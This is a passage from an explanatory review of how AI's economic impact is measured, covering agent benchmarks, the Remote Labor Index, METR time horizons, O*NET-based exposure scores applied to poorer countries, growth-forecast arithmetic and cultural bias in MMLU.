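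Wang and colleagues counted only benchmarks in which an agent acts in an interactive setting, such as a browser or desktop. They note that many neglected fields already have single-step tests, so the 0.3% figure for law understates its coverage in AI testing as a whole. Benchmark size also affects the count. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects, contributes only nine tasks because its owners keep most of the others private.

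### When one item counts as coverage

Wang and colleagues also score each benchmark's coverage, the percentage of categories that at least one of its tasks matches. Together the 43 benchmarks cover 56.5% of the job-family outline and 85.4% of the activities. The 56.5% appears to mean 13 of the 23 job families, since every job-family score in the paper is a multiple of 1/23.

A category counts as covered if one task matches it, so a benchmark with 1,000 programming tasks and one legal task would get the same credit for law as for programming. GDPval covers 11 of the 23 job families (47.8%). So does GAIA, a set of general questions for AI assistants that wasn't designed to represent occupations. The nine Remote Labor Index projects cover five families, but nine projects are too few to estimate a model's ability in five fields.

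The score is still useful for finding gaps, because reweighting can't supply evidence about a family with no matching task. To show how well a benchmark represents the families it does cover, a designer would have to compare each family's share of the tasks with its share of jobs or pay, as Wang and colleagues do separately. Even that comparison doesn't measure realism, because a task can match "management" without including any of the conflicting demands that make management difficult.

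### Synthetic tests for every occupation

Wan and colleagues, most of them at Stanford University, tried to fill the gaps cheaply. They used language models to match about 4.5 million public conversations between people and chatbots to O\*NET's 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are finer than the 41 general ones. They found at least 50 usable requests for only 143 activities, or 6.9%. They estimate that a search costing about 300 times as much would have raised this to 38.6%. Real requests are also a narrow sample, because they come only from people who already use chatbots and cover only work those people have thought of handing over.

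For the remaining activities, the team generated requests. One model plays a worker with an invented employer and job history, and an interviewer asks for a prompt that cut the time the worker spent on a particular task by 90–100%. A stronger model checks whether someone in that occupation would do such a thing and whether a chatbot could answer the prompt. If the prompt fails, the process repeats with a smaller time saving.

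The method can produce tests for every occupation, but the published results cover 226 small benchmarks: the 143 based on real requests, 40 synthetic ones for work activities and 43 synthetic ones for GDPval occupations. A model judge compares each answer with one from an older model. The team estimates that its questions for the GDPval occupations cost less than $1,000 to produce, compared with more than $500,000 for GDPval's own questions, but it considers GDPval's better.

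On 20 activities tested with both synthetic and real requests, the two sets of requests produced similar model rankings, with an average correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation with GDPval's rankings was also 0.67. Synthetic tests can therefore give a rough idea of which model is better at a given kind of work.

Wan and colleagues conclude from a separate simulation that current models could save substantial time on at least half the tasks in 46.6% of occupations. A model again plays a worker, breaks a task into steps, and estimates how many minutes each step takes and how many a chatbot would save. For a programmer's task, for example, it estimated that designing a workflow diagram would take 60 minutes and that a chatbot would save 25 of them. The team ran the simulation three times for each task and took the median.

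"Substantial" here means at least a quarter of the time. If all the tasks in a job take equally long, an occupation could qualify with a total time saving of one-eighth. The percentage is a share of 857 occupations, not of workers.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. When the team asked a model to score the same tasks against a fixed list of AI capabilities, the share of occupations rose to 68.7%. For a restaurant host taking reservations, the list-based method estimated a time saving of 80–100%. The simulation estimated 0–25%, because a chatbot without access to the restaurant's booking system can do little. The simulation seems more realistic in that case, but no one timed a real host to check this.

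A simulated worker can describe only what models have learned about a job from text, so it will miss shortcuts and delays that nobody has written about, such as the ten minutes lost each morning because two systems don't share passwords. The check for answerable prompts also removes work that depends on missing information. The tests therefore favour tasks that suit a chatbot, which raises the study's estimates of time saved, although leaving out agents lowers them. The synthetic tests cover all of O\*NET's categories, but they can't establish how long the work takes, how well a model does it on the job, or whether an employer would accept the result.

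### Projects that clients paid for

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from a labour market instead of a government database. They bought samples of past work from freelancers on Upwork, a website where clients hire people for remote projects, and added some projects from elsewhere. Each of the 240 projects has a brief, the client's files and the professional's finished work. One project was to make five animated videos of a new set of earbuds, and another was to build a web game in which players merge falling objects.

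The team rejected O\*NET as a way to classify these projects because it describes the continuing duties of long-term jobs. Some of its activities, such as "Retrieve information from electronic sources", are also too general for a match to show much about the range of work in a test.

The 358 freelancers who supplied samples had worked an average of 2,341 hours on Upwork and earned an average of $23,364 there. Dividing the averages gives about $10 an hour, compared with the $40 minimum that OpenAI paid GDPval's experts. The projects in the index paid about $22 an hour on average. Mazeika and colleagues don't give the freelancers' countries. These rates suggest that many live outside the richest countries, though pay is only indirect evidence of location. One public brief includes an apartment plan in metres but requires furniture layouts in feet and inches, which also suggests that the work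 crosses borders.

The index is therefore less tied to American workers than GDPval, but its sample is narrow in other ways. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that needs teamwork or conversation with the client, work whose results take time to appear, and anything that graders can't open in a web browser. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and is weighted towards video, design, 3D models and audio. They also left out most writing because AI could already do much of it, so the score is lower than it would be for freelance work as a whole.

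Human graders judge every project on whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the professional's. Graders agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round, but almost all the AI's work failed, and two graders who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The team's manual check of every pass is better evidence that the scores were sound.

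The Center for AI Safety runs the index with the data company Scale AI. The best agent completed 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In July 2026 the centre's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. An earlier figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, covered only 218 of the 240 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元.

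Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. The newer models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise drafts. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. These conditions are closer to how a business would use an agent, but they make the difference between the 2025 and 2026 scores a poor measure of how much the models alone improved.

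The July results are also relevant to Wan and colleagues' use of model judges. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and tuned it to match human grades on older models. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human graders passed 6.3%, but it still ranked the models in almost the right order. If other model judges behave the same way, their scores are more reliable for comparing models than for estimating how much work a model can do.

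### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, measures capability by the length of the tasks that a model can finish. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for a task on which the model has a 50% chance of success. Kwa, West and colleagues describe the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They time people on a set of tasks, run models on the same set and fit a curve that can be written as:

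chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and b is 1, the model has an 80% chance of success on a 15-minute task and a 20% chance on a four-hour task.

The original 170 tasks came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with some general research and reasoning. They ranged from software decisions that take a few seconds to research problems that take a day. People made more than 800 timed attempts, totalling about 2,500 hours. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. These details don't identify their countries.

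A model's measured time horizon depends on which people are timed doing the tasks. METR found that contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers of its own code to fix the same problems. Timing the maintainers instead would shorten the same model's horizon on such tasks by a similar factor. Wang and colleagues likewise object that completion times mix the difficulty of a task with the ability of the person doing it.

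In its first results, from March 2025, METR estimated the leading model's horizon at about an hour and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, its estimate for the leading model had passed ten hours, with a very wide margin of error because few of the tasks take that long.

The time-horizon method doesn't work on the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken the freelancers, and found that models did no worse on the longer ones. Agents could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but failed at music transcription that a skilled person does quickly. A model that completes about 16% of projects whatever their length never reaches a 50% chance of success, so it has no time horizon on that work. An architect or a video editor therefore can't use a ten-hour horizon on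 METR's tasks to work out which of their ten-hour jobs an agent could do.

### What the scores predict

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, compared GDPval and the Remote Labor Index with APEX-Agents. APEX-Agents is a benchmark from Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI developers. It has 480 tasks from three highly paid jobs: investment banking analyst, management consultant and corporate lawyer.

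| | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents | GDPval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of tasks | Past freelance projects | Written by professionals in three jobs | Written by professionals in 44 occupations |
| Usual output | Video, images, 3D models, audio | Text answers | Office documents |
| Average human time | 29 hours | 2 hours | 7 hours |
| Grader | People | A model with a checklist | People |
| Top score, February 2026 | 4% | 30% | 74% |

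Brand and Burnham expect rising scores to go with greater usefulness, but they don't think even near-perfect scores would mean AI could take over whole professions. All three tests allow a single attempt at fixed instructions, without the questions and feedback of ordinary work. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files the task needs. APEX-Agents adds irrelevant and duplicate files, which is closer to a real office. But its designers used language models to make the tasks harder, so the tasks may not be typical of the three jobs it covers.

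The review predicts that professionals would spend less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it, as programmers already do with coding agents. This prediction is a judgement based on how the tests work, because Brand and Burnham had no data linking test scores to later changes in employment or output.

### Does convenience explain the choice of tasks?

Wang and colleagues infer from the pattern of tests that designers favour work that is easy to specify and check, but they did not interview the designers. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, agree that benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade. The exclusions from the Remote Labor Index are more direct evidence, because several exist only to make grading possible.

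The difficulty of grading is a good explanation for why agent benchmarks leave out law and management. Both fields are largely digital, so a lack of files can't be the reason. A program can test whether repaired software runs, but judging a contract or a plan to reorganise a department takes an expert, and two experts may disagree.

Motives other than convenience would produce much the same pattern, since benchmark designers are often programmers and AI companies sell coding tools. Mazeika and colleagues left out most writing because it was too easy for AI, though it would have been convenient to include. APEX-Agents shows that a company can test AI on corporate law if it pays lawyers. But about 90% of its tasks require a text answer, which a model checks against a list of facts. Convenience may explain the choice of tasks within an occupation better than the choice of occupations.

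The main defence of testing agents so heavily on programming is that the skill carries over to other work. An agent that can program can also build a spreadsheet, clean sales records or draw a chart, and Wang and colleagues accept that better programming could speed up work in many fields. The July results from the Remote Labor Index support this. The testers ran three models inside Claude Code and Codex, two products made for programmers, and gave them control of a desktop. The models used these tools to produce architectural plans and animations, and all three beat every earlier score.

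Wan and colleagues compared tests of 20 activities that appear often in public chatbot conversations with tests of 20 that don't. Models ranked in a similar order on both, with a correlation of 0.86. However, models wrote and graded both sets of tests, which may account for part of the agreement.

A model can rank similarly on two benchmarks but have very different success rates. In Brand and Burnham's review, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 led both APEX-Agents, with 30%, and the Remote Labor Index, with 4%. Even within software, a benchmark score supports a fairly narrow claim. According to *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026), SWE-bench shows whether an agent can write a fix that passes the tests for a known problem, but not whether it can work out what a client wants, review a colleague's code or put a change safely into use.

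Epoch AI's trials on its own work show that a high general score doesn't guarantee professional results. In October 2026 Hong and colleagues reported that the leading models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average on Epoch AI's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested the two newer models and four others against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. None of the six met it, including the two that lead its index of general benchmarks. The tasks come from a single research group, so the result may not be typical, but it gives firms good reason to try a model on their own work before relying on a general ranking.

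## American exposure scores applied to other countries

Exposure scores cover far more kinds of work than any benchmark because raters judge tasks from short descriptions instead of running tests. Judging whether AI could speed up a task this way is quick enough to do for every occupation in O\*NET. The descriptions are of American work, but economists now use the scores to estimate exposure in countries where people do the same jobs with different tools, or mostly do other jobs.

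### How the 2023 scores were made

The most widely cited scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou et al., 2023), a study by researchers at OpenAI, OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania. It uses 19,265 task statements from O\*NET, covering 1,016 occupations. Human annotators and OpenAI's GPT-4 judged whether a language model would cut the time each task takes by at least half, with no loss of quality.

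The raters classed a task as directly exposed if a general chatbot would be enough to halve the time it takes. Other tasks would need extra software built around the model, or the ability to interpret images, to get the same saving, and the rest are not exposed. The most common version of the score gives a directly exposed task 1 point, a task that needs extra software or vision half a point, and an unexposed task nothing.

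Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which three are directly exposed, four are exposed only with extra software, and three are unexposed. If tasks that need extra software count half, the job's score is (3 + 4 × 0.5) / 10, or 50%. The score would be 30% if those tasks didn't count and 70% if they counted fully. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) argue that no data can settle how much such tasks should count. They also used seven newer models to rate real jobs' tasks again. Compared with the 2023 scores, they found fewer exposed workers when tasks that need extra software counted half, but more when only directly exposed tasks counted.

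Most of the measured exposure depends on this extra software. Eloundou and colleagues estimated that a language model alone could greatly speed up about 15% of American work tasks, compared with 47–56% once companies had built tools around it. Based on human ratings, only 3% of American workers had more than half their tasks exposed to the model alone, but up to 49% did with the extra software. Such tools can connect to a customer database or an accounting system in an American office, but they have nothing to connect to in a firm that keeps its accounts in a paper ledger.

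The definition of exposure covers helping workers as well as replacing them, so a high score doesn't mean that a job will disappear. Eloundou and colleagues did not forecast when firms would adopt the technology. They also pointed out that their employment data mainly cover formal employees, as GDPval's pay figures do.

### From American occupations to national totals

Most countries report employment using ISCO-08, an international classification with 436 detailed groups, while American statistics use their own codes. A crosswalk is a table that matches the two. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) describes a fairly careful one. It converts the newest O\*NET codes to older American codes, matches those to international groups, and splits the weight equally when one American code matches several groups. It covers 433 of the 436 groups with 403 distinct sets of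 tasks.

Other crosswalks lose much more detail. An earlier one by the first author matched only the broadest categories, so 440 Colombian occupations shared nine sets of tasks. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from rich countries. A Danish study of chatbot use could include only occupations that matched cleanly between the classifications, and a British study had to assume that the jobs it matched were equivalent.

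With a score for each international group, an economist can calculate a national figure:

national exposure = sum over occupations of (share of the country's jobs × fixed score)

The table applies the formula to two invented countries.

| Occupation group | Fixed score | Share of jobs, richer country | Share of jobs, poorer country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office staff | 60% | 50% | 10% |
| Shop and service staff | 30% | 30% | 30% |
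| Farm and manual workers | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| **National exposure** | | **41%** | **21%** |

The formula accounts for the poorer country having fewer office workers, but it assumes that an office worker there does the same tasks as an American one, with the same software, records and internet connection, and that AI is worth paying for at local wages. If actual conditions there cut the country's three scores to 30%, 10% and 5%, its exposure would be 9%, less than half of what the formula gives.

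Economists ran into this problem during the pandemic, when they used O\*NET to estimate how many jobs people could do from home. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño cite later research that found the method overstated the number in poorer countries, where people in the same occupations use fewer digital tools.

### Use in policy work

Lund and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere's research lab, traced a sample of studies from 2024 to 2026 that build on the 2023 scores. The studies came from universities, research organisations, AI companies and governments. One report on career pathways drew on the scores only through two other studies. Lund and colleagues argue that the original paper stated its limits openly, but that later users often leave them out. They advise governments to check scores built from another country's occupations locally before relying on them. They also note that O\*NET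 has no separate category for data workers, the people, often in poorer countries, who label the examples AI models learn from.

The scores also depend on the rater. Lund and colleagues report that when other researchers applied the 2023 rules with three newer models, average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. An error of that size could matter as much as the choice of country.

According to Mouchel and colleagues, the OECD, the ILO, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Economic Forum all rely on task-based exposure, though not always on the 2023 scores. The IMF's best-known estimate, from 2024, is that AI could affect about 40% of jobs worldwide, 60% in advanced economies and 26% in low-income countries. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review by ILO staff and university researchers, uses a much stricter threshold and puts the share of jobs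 with high exposure at 5.5% in high-income countries and 0.4% in low-income ones.

These international estimates mostly adjust for each country's mix of jobs, not for how people do those jobs. The IMF also publishes an index of how prepared each country is for AI, which covers digital infrastructure and skills, but a poor score on it doesn't lower the estimated exposure of that country's accountants. The ILO's revised 2025 index avoids the crosswalk from American occupations by rating tasks directly in the international classification, with checks by workers and experts, but it still gives an occupation the same score in every country.

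There is some evidence that American scores work abroad. Lund and colleagues describe a study by Klein Teeselink and Carey that used the 2023 scores as its main measure and covered hundreds of millions of job adverts in 39 countries. Adverts for highly exposed occupations fell by 6.1%. The scores therefore seem to identify occupations that are changing, at least among advertised jobs. The study provides less evidence about informal work, which is rarely advertised.

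### The same task judged in 124 economies

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, replaced the fixed score with a separate judgement for each country. They gave a Google language model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one O\*NET task and the name of one country at a time. This produced 2.33 million labels, covering 18,797 tasks in each of 124 economies that have about 99% of the world's population.

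The model had to rate each task from 0 to 3 according to what was possible in an ordinary workplace in the given country around 2026, ignoring leading firms, isolated pilots and donor-dependent projects. A task counts as exposed at level 2 or 3, which means employers could shift a meaningful part of it from people to technology at acceptable quality and cost. The model labelled securities trading as automatable in Australia but not in Burundi, on the grounds that Burundi lacked electronic markets. It labelled calculating bills and commissions as work that standard business software could already do in both Burundi and Saudi Arabia.

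Garg and colleagues then compared each local label with the American label for the same task. In low-income economies, 43.2% of all task-country pairs were exposed according to the American label but not the local one. In high-income economies, the figure was 6.7%.

The 43.2% is a share of all tasks, including those that the American label counts as unexposed. Under the local labels, an average of about 57% of tasks are exposed in the United States and Canada, compared with about 15% in the low-income countries of sub-Saharan Africa. American labels would therefore overstate exposure in those African countries almost fourfold. National figures range from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China, so local conditions don't always reduce exposure below the American level.

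The size of the drop varies by occupation, as these average ratings on the 0–3 scale show.

| Occupation | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and audit clerks | 2.91 | 1.85 |
| Accountants and auditors | 2.32 | 1.22 |
| Cashiers | 2.12 | 0.97 |
| Interpreters and translators | 1.70 | 1.07 |
| Software developers | 1.62 | 0.66 |
| Farm labourers (crops) | 1.59 | 0.33 |
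| Childcare workers | 0.64 | 0.10 |

The exposure rating falls by about a third for bookkeeping clerks and by about four-fifths for farm labourers. Interpreters rank below cashiers in rich countries and above them in poor ones. Across all occupations, the median correlation with the American ranking is 0.95 for rich countries and 0.76 for the poorest group. On average, 4.6 of the ten most exposed occupations in a low-income country also appear in the American top ten. A labour ministry there that used the American list to choose ten occupations for retraining would typically miss more than half of the ten most exposed according to local labels.

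American scores misjudge the overall level of exposure in other countries more than they misjudge the ranking of occupations. Garg and colleagues break down the variation in exposure across countries and occupations. Differences between occupations that hold in every country account for 48.8%, and differences between countries that apply to all occupations account for 43.9%. Only 7.3% comes from particular occupations being unusually exposed in particular countries. Lowering every score in a country by the same amount would therefore remove much of the error, although it couldn't correct the ranking.

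The Atlas covers all automation, including robots and ordinary software, so its figures can't be used directly to correct an AI exposure score. Simple rule-based software accounts for more than half of the exposed tasks in low-income countries. AI is central to how technology could do 43% of all tasks in high-income countries, but only 6% in low-income ones. This difference suggests that American scores for AI alone might be even less accurate for low-income countries than American scores for automation in general.

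Two features of the method limit how far the 43.2% applies to real jobs. It weights every task equally, so securities trading in Burundi counts as much as a task that thousands of Burundians do every day. The tasks also still come from O\*NET, an American list. The Atlas has a label for whether an American farm task is exposed in Malawi, but none for work that O\*NET omits. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that this is a particular problem for informal work.

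### How far firm data support the labels

A language model assigned every label in the Atlas, and it may have rated poor countries lower based on little more than their poverty. The same model wrote the reasons for each label, so they can't show whether this happened.

Garg and colleagues checked whether the labels were stable. They gave the same tasks to a second model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, without naming a country. The two models' labels for whether a task was exposed matched in 75.1% of cases. When they reworded the instructions to the original model, the labels matched in 84–89% of cases. The labels also correlate at 0.75 with the human ratings from 2023, but only 98 tasks had these ratings. These checks concern the tasks themselves, and none involved workers or managers in poorer countries.

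Data on the technology firms use provide a stronger test. The World Bank's Firm Adoption of Technology survey records whether firms handle tasks such as accounting or stock control by hand, with standard software or with more advanced systems. Garg and colleagues had usable data from 12 countries, including Bangladesh, Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Ghana and Kenya. They fitted one model that used the same industry scores everywhere and another that used local scores. They tested both by leaving out one country at a time and predicting how advanced its firms' technology was. The local scores gave better predictions in 11 of the 12 countries and reduced the typical error by 12.6%.

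The second test used Eurostat figures on the share of firms that use AI. The comparison model already included fixed scores and an index of each country's preparedness for AI. Adding the local AI labels improved the predictions in 19 of 23 countries and reduced the typical error by about 8%.

The two tests answer part of the objection. Arbitrary labels would be unlikely to improve predictions in so many countries the researchers had left out. But the improvement comes from broad differences between countries. In the World Bank data, once Garg and colleagues removed the averages for each country, industry and type of business activity, what remained of the labels explained less than 0.1% of the variation. In the Eurostat data, the labels ranked sectors within a country no better than labels shuffled between countries.

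In the World Bank test, the model with fixed scores had no information about the countries. Adjusting for national income alone might have improved it just as much, so the test can't rule out that the language model's advantage came mainly from information about which countries were poor. The Eurostat comparison uses a stronger baseline, but it covers only Europe, where American scores should be least misleading. The World Bank survey does cover poor countries, but it measures technology in general.

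The firm data are therefore good evidence that fixed American scores are too high in poor countries, but they don't confirm the 43.2% figure and can't show whether any single task in Burundi is labeled correctly. People who do those tasks there would need to check the labels, perhaps starting with a few hundred tasks in a few countries.

### Farm work in the Delegation Divide index

Local labels can't correct for tasks missing from the list. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño faced this problem when they built an index of how much work people could hand over to AI agents. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated 18,796 O\*NET tasks on four levels, from no useful role for an agent to completing the whole task. The researchers then used a crosswalk and national employment data to calculate results for 146 countries.

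Tasks that people could at least partly hand over to an AI agent make up an estimated 35.2% of working time worldwide, but those they could hand over entirely make up only 2.5%. The first figure is 48.7% in high-income countries and 22.5% in low-income ones. Each occupation has the same score everywhere, so this "delegation divide" comes almost entirely from the mix of jobs. Poorer countries have more farmers, craft workers and labourers, whose jobs involve physical work, such as digging and sewing, that an AI agent can't do.

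The estimate for farmers rests on only 193 task statements, about 1% of the total, that mainly describe skilled farm, forestry and fishery work. The international group they represent includes most small farmers, who make up a large part of the workforce in many poor countries.

To see how much the American list mattered, Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño repeated the analysis with a European database of the skills each occupation needs. They compared the slopes, which measure how many percentage points the delegable share rises for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of income per person. A slope of 7.23 means that a country with ten times another's income per person has a delegable share about 17 points higher.

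| Source of the work descriptions | Slope | Extra delegable work at ten times the income |
|---|---|---|
| O\*NET for all occupations | 7.23 | 17 points |
| European skills for farm, forestry and fishery work only | 6.92 | 16 points |
| European skills for all occupations | 4.66 | 11 points |

Switching entirely to European descriptions of work makes the exposure gap between rich and poor countries about a third smaller. Farming accounts for only about an eighth of that change, so the shortage of farm tasks in O\*NET seems to matter less than how the two databases describe all other work.

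The comparison can't isolate the effect of using American data, because the European database lists skills instead of tasks and counts each skill in an occupation equally, and only one of the two models rated it. Both databases also come from rich regions. If both mostly describe mechanised farms, we learn little about someone who grows maize with a hoe by swapping one for the other.

The choice of rater matters at least as much as the choice of database. The worldwide figure is 35.3% using Sonnet's ratings alone and 51.4% using Haiku's. The published figure is close to Sonnet's because the researchers took the lower rating whenever the models disagreed. Student raters, led by one of the researchers, rated 300 tasks without seeing the models' answers. They mostly agreed with the models, but judged that people could hand over 45.7% of the tasks at least in part, compared with 36.7% for the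 models.

The Atlas and the European skills data suggest opposite corrections to the delegation divide. The true gap is wider than 7.23 if local conditions make the same task harder to automate in a poor country, and narrower if the American task list exaggerates differences between occupations. No one has yet measured both effects on the same jobs, so the size of the gap remains uncertain, though exposure rises with income in both databases.

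### From exposure to a growth forecast

An exposure score can affect a growth forecast directly. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the economic gains from AI with a rule that comes from a result called Hulten's theorem. If AI works by making existing tasks cheaper, then:

GDP gain = share of output affected × average cost saving

If AI affects tasks that account for 20% of output and makes them 15% cheaper on average, GDP rises by 0.2 × 15%, or 3%. Acemoglu takes the share of affected tasks from existing exposure estimates. A later forecast for the United States, Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), also uses the share of affected tasks and the average cost savings.

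The rule multiplies the two numbers, so a share that is four times too high makes the gain four times too high. The table shows this for an invented low-income country. The fourfold gap between its first two rows is similar to the one the Atlas suggests for low-income African countries.

| Assumptions (invented) | Share of output affected | Average cost saving | GDP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| American scores and American savings | 24% | 25% | 6.0% |
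| Local scores and American savings | 6% | 25% | 1.5% |
| Local scores and local savings | 6% | 10% | 0.6% |

Spread over ten years, the gain in the first row adds almost 0.6 percentage points to annual growth, and the gain in the second adds about 0.15. The third row also accounts for lower wages, which reduce the saving on each task, as in the GDPval example. The two errors multiply, making the first forecast ten times too high. A finance ministry that borrowed against that forecast would collect much less tax than it expected.

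The rule needs a share of output, but national exposure figures usually give a share of jobs, which causes an error in the other direction. In poorer countries, farming often provides a much larger share of jobs than of output. Suppose that farming has 46% of jobs and 20% of output, roughly as in India, and that exposure is 5% for farming and 40% for all other work (both scores are invented). National exposure is then 24% when weighted by jobs and 33% when weighted by output. A forecaster who put the jobs-weighted figure into the rule would underestimate the gain by more than a quarter, even if both exposure scores were correct.

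Multiplying share by saving also assumes that firms adopt AI wherever it would pay. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues criticise exposure measures for ignoring the economic, legal and social factors that decide whether and how fast firms adopt it. The Atlas accounts for some of these factors because its questions are about typical workplaces, but it too measures what is feasible, not what firms have done.

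### Low exposure now and larger gains later

American scores can overstate what AI could do in a poor country today and still lead a forecaster to underestimate its eventual effect. The Atlas labels describe workplaces around 2026. Garg and colleagues found that income per person and internet use best predicted a country's exposed share, and the reasons given for the labels often include missing machinery, digital records or connected systems. These are associations, so they don't prove that faster internet would raise exposure. But many of these conditions can change during a ten-year forecast period.

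Suppose firms in the invented country above digitise their records and the share of output affected rises from 6% to 18%. With the local saving of 10%, the eventual gain is 1.8% instead of 0.6%, which is still less than a third of the original forecast. A single exposure score can't represent this change, so a forecaster needs one figure for current conditions, another for the end of the period, and a reason to expect conditions to improve.

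Exposure scores measure time saved on work that people already do, so they also miss the gains from giving people a service they lacked. In a district with one crop adviser for 5,000 farmers, halving the time she needs for each case would hardly change the national figure, because crop advisers are a tiny share of employment. If AI instead gave equally good advice to every farmer with a phone, the benefit would appear as larger harvests. Farming has a low exposure score, so the forecast would include almost none of that benefit. Acemoglu's rule has the same gap when it relies on these scores, because it starts from the cost of existing tasks.

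The evidence that AI can supply scarce expertise in this way is limited. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that beginners tend to gain more than experts from language models on simple tasks, but that results for complex tasks are mixed. In the customer service study described earlier, the novices who gained most had computers, an employer and a written record of how skilled colleagues handled similar problems. A farmer has none of these, and bad advice could cost her a season's income.

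Low exposure doesn't protect workers either. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño warn against reading their low scores for poor countries as a sign of protection, since the scores only mean that agents can't reach most of the work. A low national average can also hide a few very exposed occupations. Bookkeeping clerks in low-income countries have a higher Atlas rating than software developers in high-income ones, and Garg and colleagues judge that technology would mostly replace clerks' work rather than assist with it. In a country where few people have salaried office jobs, a government could reasonably expect little effect on total employment and still need a plan for its clerks.

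## Exam questions and the regions they ask about

The best-known set of exam questions for language models is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. It has about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to law. All the questions are in English, and some subjects, such as US history, are specifically American.

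MMLU became a standard test for new models, and developers who wanted to evaluate them in other languages usually translated it. One widely used version was translated into 26 languages with ChatGPT, and OpenAI later released a version that professional translators had put into 14 languages. Even a good translation keeps the same questions, so the Swahili version has no more about East Africa than the English original.

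### American and European content in MMLU

*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the exam depends on knowing a particular part of the world. Its 200 annotators, some paid and some volunteers, reviewed 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each subject, and marked whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. At least three people reviewed each question, and a mark counted if at least half of them agreed on it.

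*Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024), the longer version of the paper, reports that the annotators found 792 culture-dependent questions (28%) and 2,058 culture-neutral ones. Of the questions about a region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. Of those about a culture, 86.5% concerned Western culture, mostly that of the United States, while 4% concerned South Asia and 1.1% Africa.

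The combined 84.9% for North America and Europe is a share of the regional questions only. These make up roughly 19% of the sample, so about 16% of all the questions require knowledge of those two regions. The regional questions also cluster in a few subjects. The annotators marked 68% of humanities questions as culture-dependent, but only about 3% of science and mathematics questions.

The 28% may be too low for the full exam, because the sample counts every subject equally. The moral scenarios subject makes up about 6% of MMLU's questions but under 2% of the sample, and the annotators marked all of its sampled questions as culture-dependent. But they did so partly because the instructions refer to moral standards in the US, and that reference may not make the questions much harder.

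### What happens to the rankings

Singh and colleagues tested 14 models in 42 languages. For each language, they ranked the models on the whole sample and again on each group of questions, then counted how many places the models moved. Added up across all 14 models, the moves averaged 3.7 places per language on the culture-neutral questions and 7.3 on the culture-dependent ones, or about a quarter of a place and half a place per model. The paper's phrase "an average shift of 7.3 positions" is easy to misread as a figure for each model.

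Culture may not explain all of the difference. The neutral questions are 72% of the whole sample, so the two rankings were bound to be similar. The culture-dependent group is smaller, which makes its ranking noisier. More than half of its questions are in the humanities and hardly any are in science, so a model that is better at mathematics than history would fall in this ranking whichever country the history came from. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small Chinese model, dropped three places in five languages, including Chinese. The test can't show whether the model lacked American knowledge or was weak in the humanities.

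Average scores are no clearer. The larger open models got 66.8% of the culture-dependent questions right and 61.6% of the neutral ones, probably because the neutral ones include more medicine and science, which are harder subjects. But on a smaller set with equal numbers of both kinds, models did worse on the culture-dependent questions.

Even the culture-dependent group doesn't test knowledge of the places where people speak the 42 languages. Singh and colleagues improved the translations and labelled the questions but added no new ones.

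### One question, translated and replaced

An MMLU question about voting in the United States shows why better translation can't solve this problem. Test-takers must pick the false statement out of four. The false one is that registered voters with a GED, a certificate for people who left high school early, vote less often than high school dropouts. One of the statements counted as true is that more women than men have voted in every presidential election since 1980.

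A translator preparing this question for Kenya would have to explain "GED" or leave the initials, because Swahili has no word for it. A clear, natural translation would still be about American voters. A correct answer would show that the model can use its knowledge of the United States when asked in Swahili, which is a real ability but not one that a civics teacher in Mombasa often needs.

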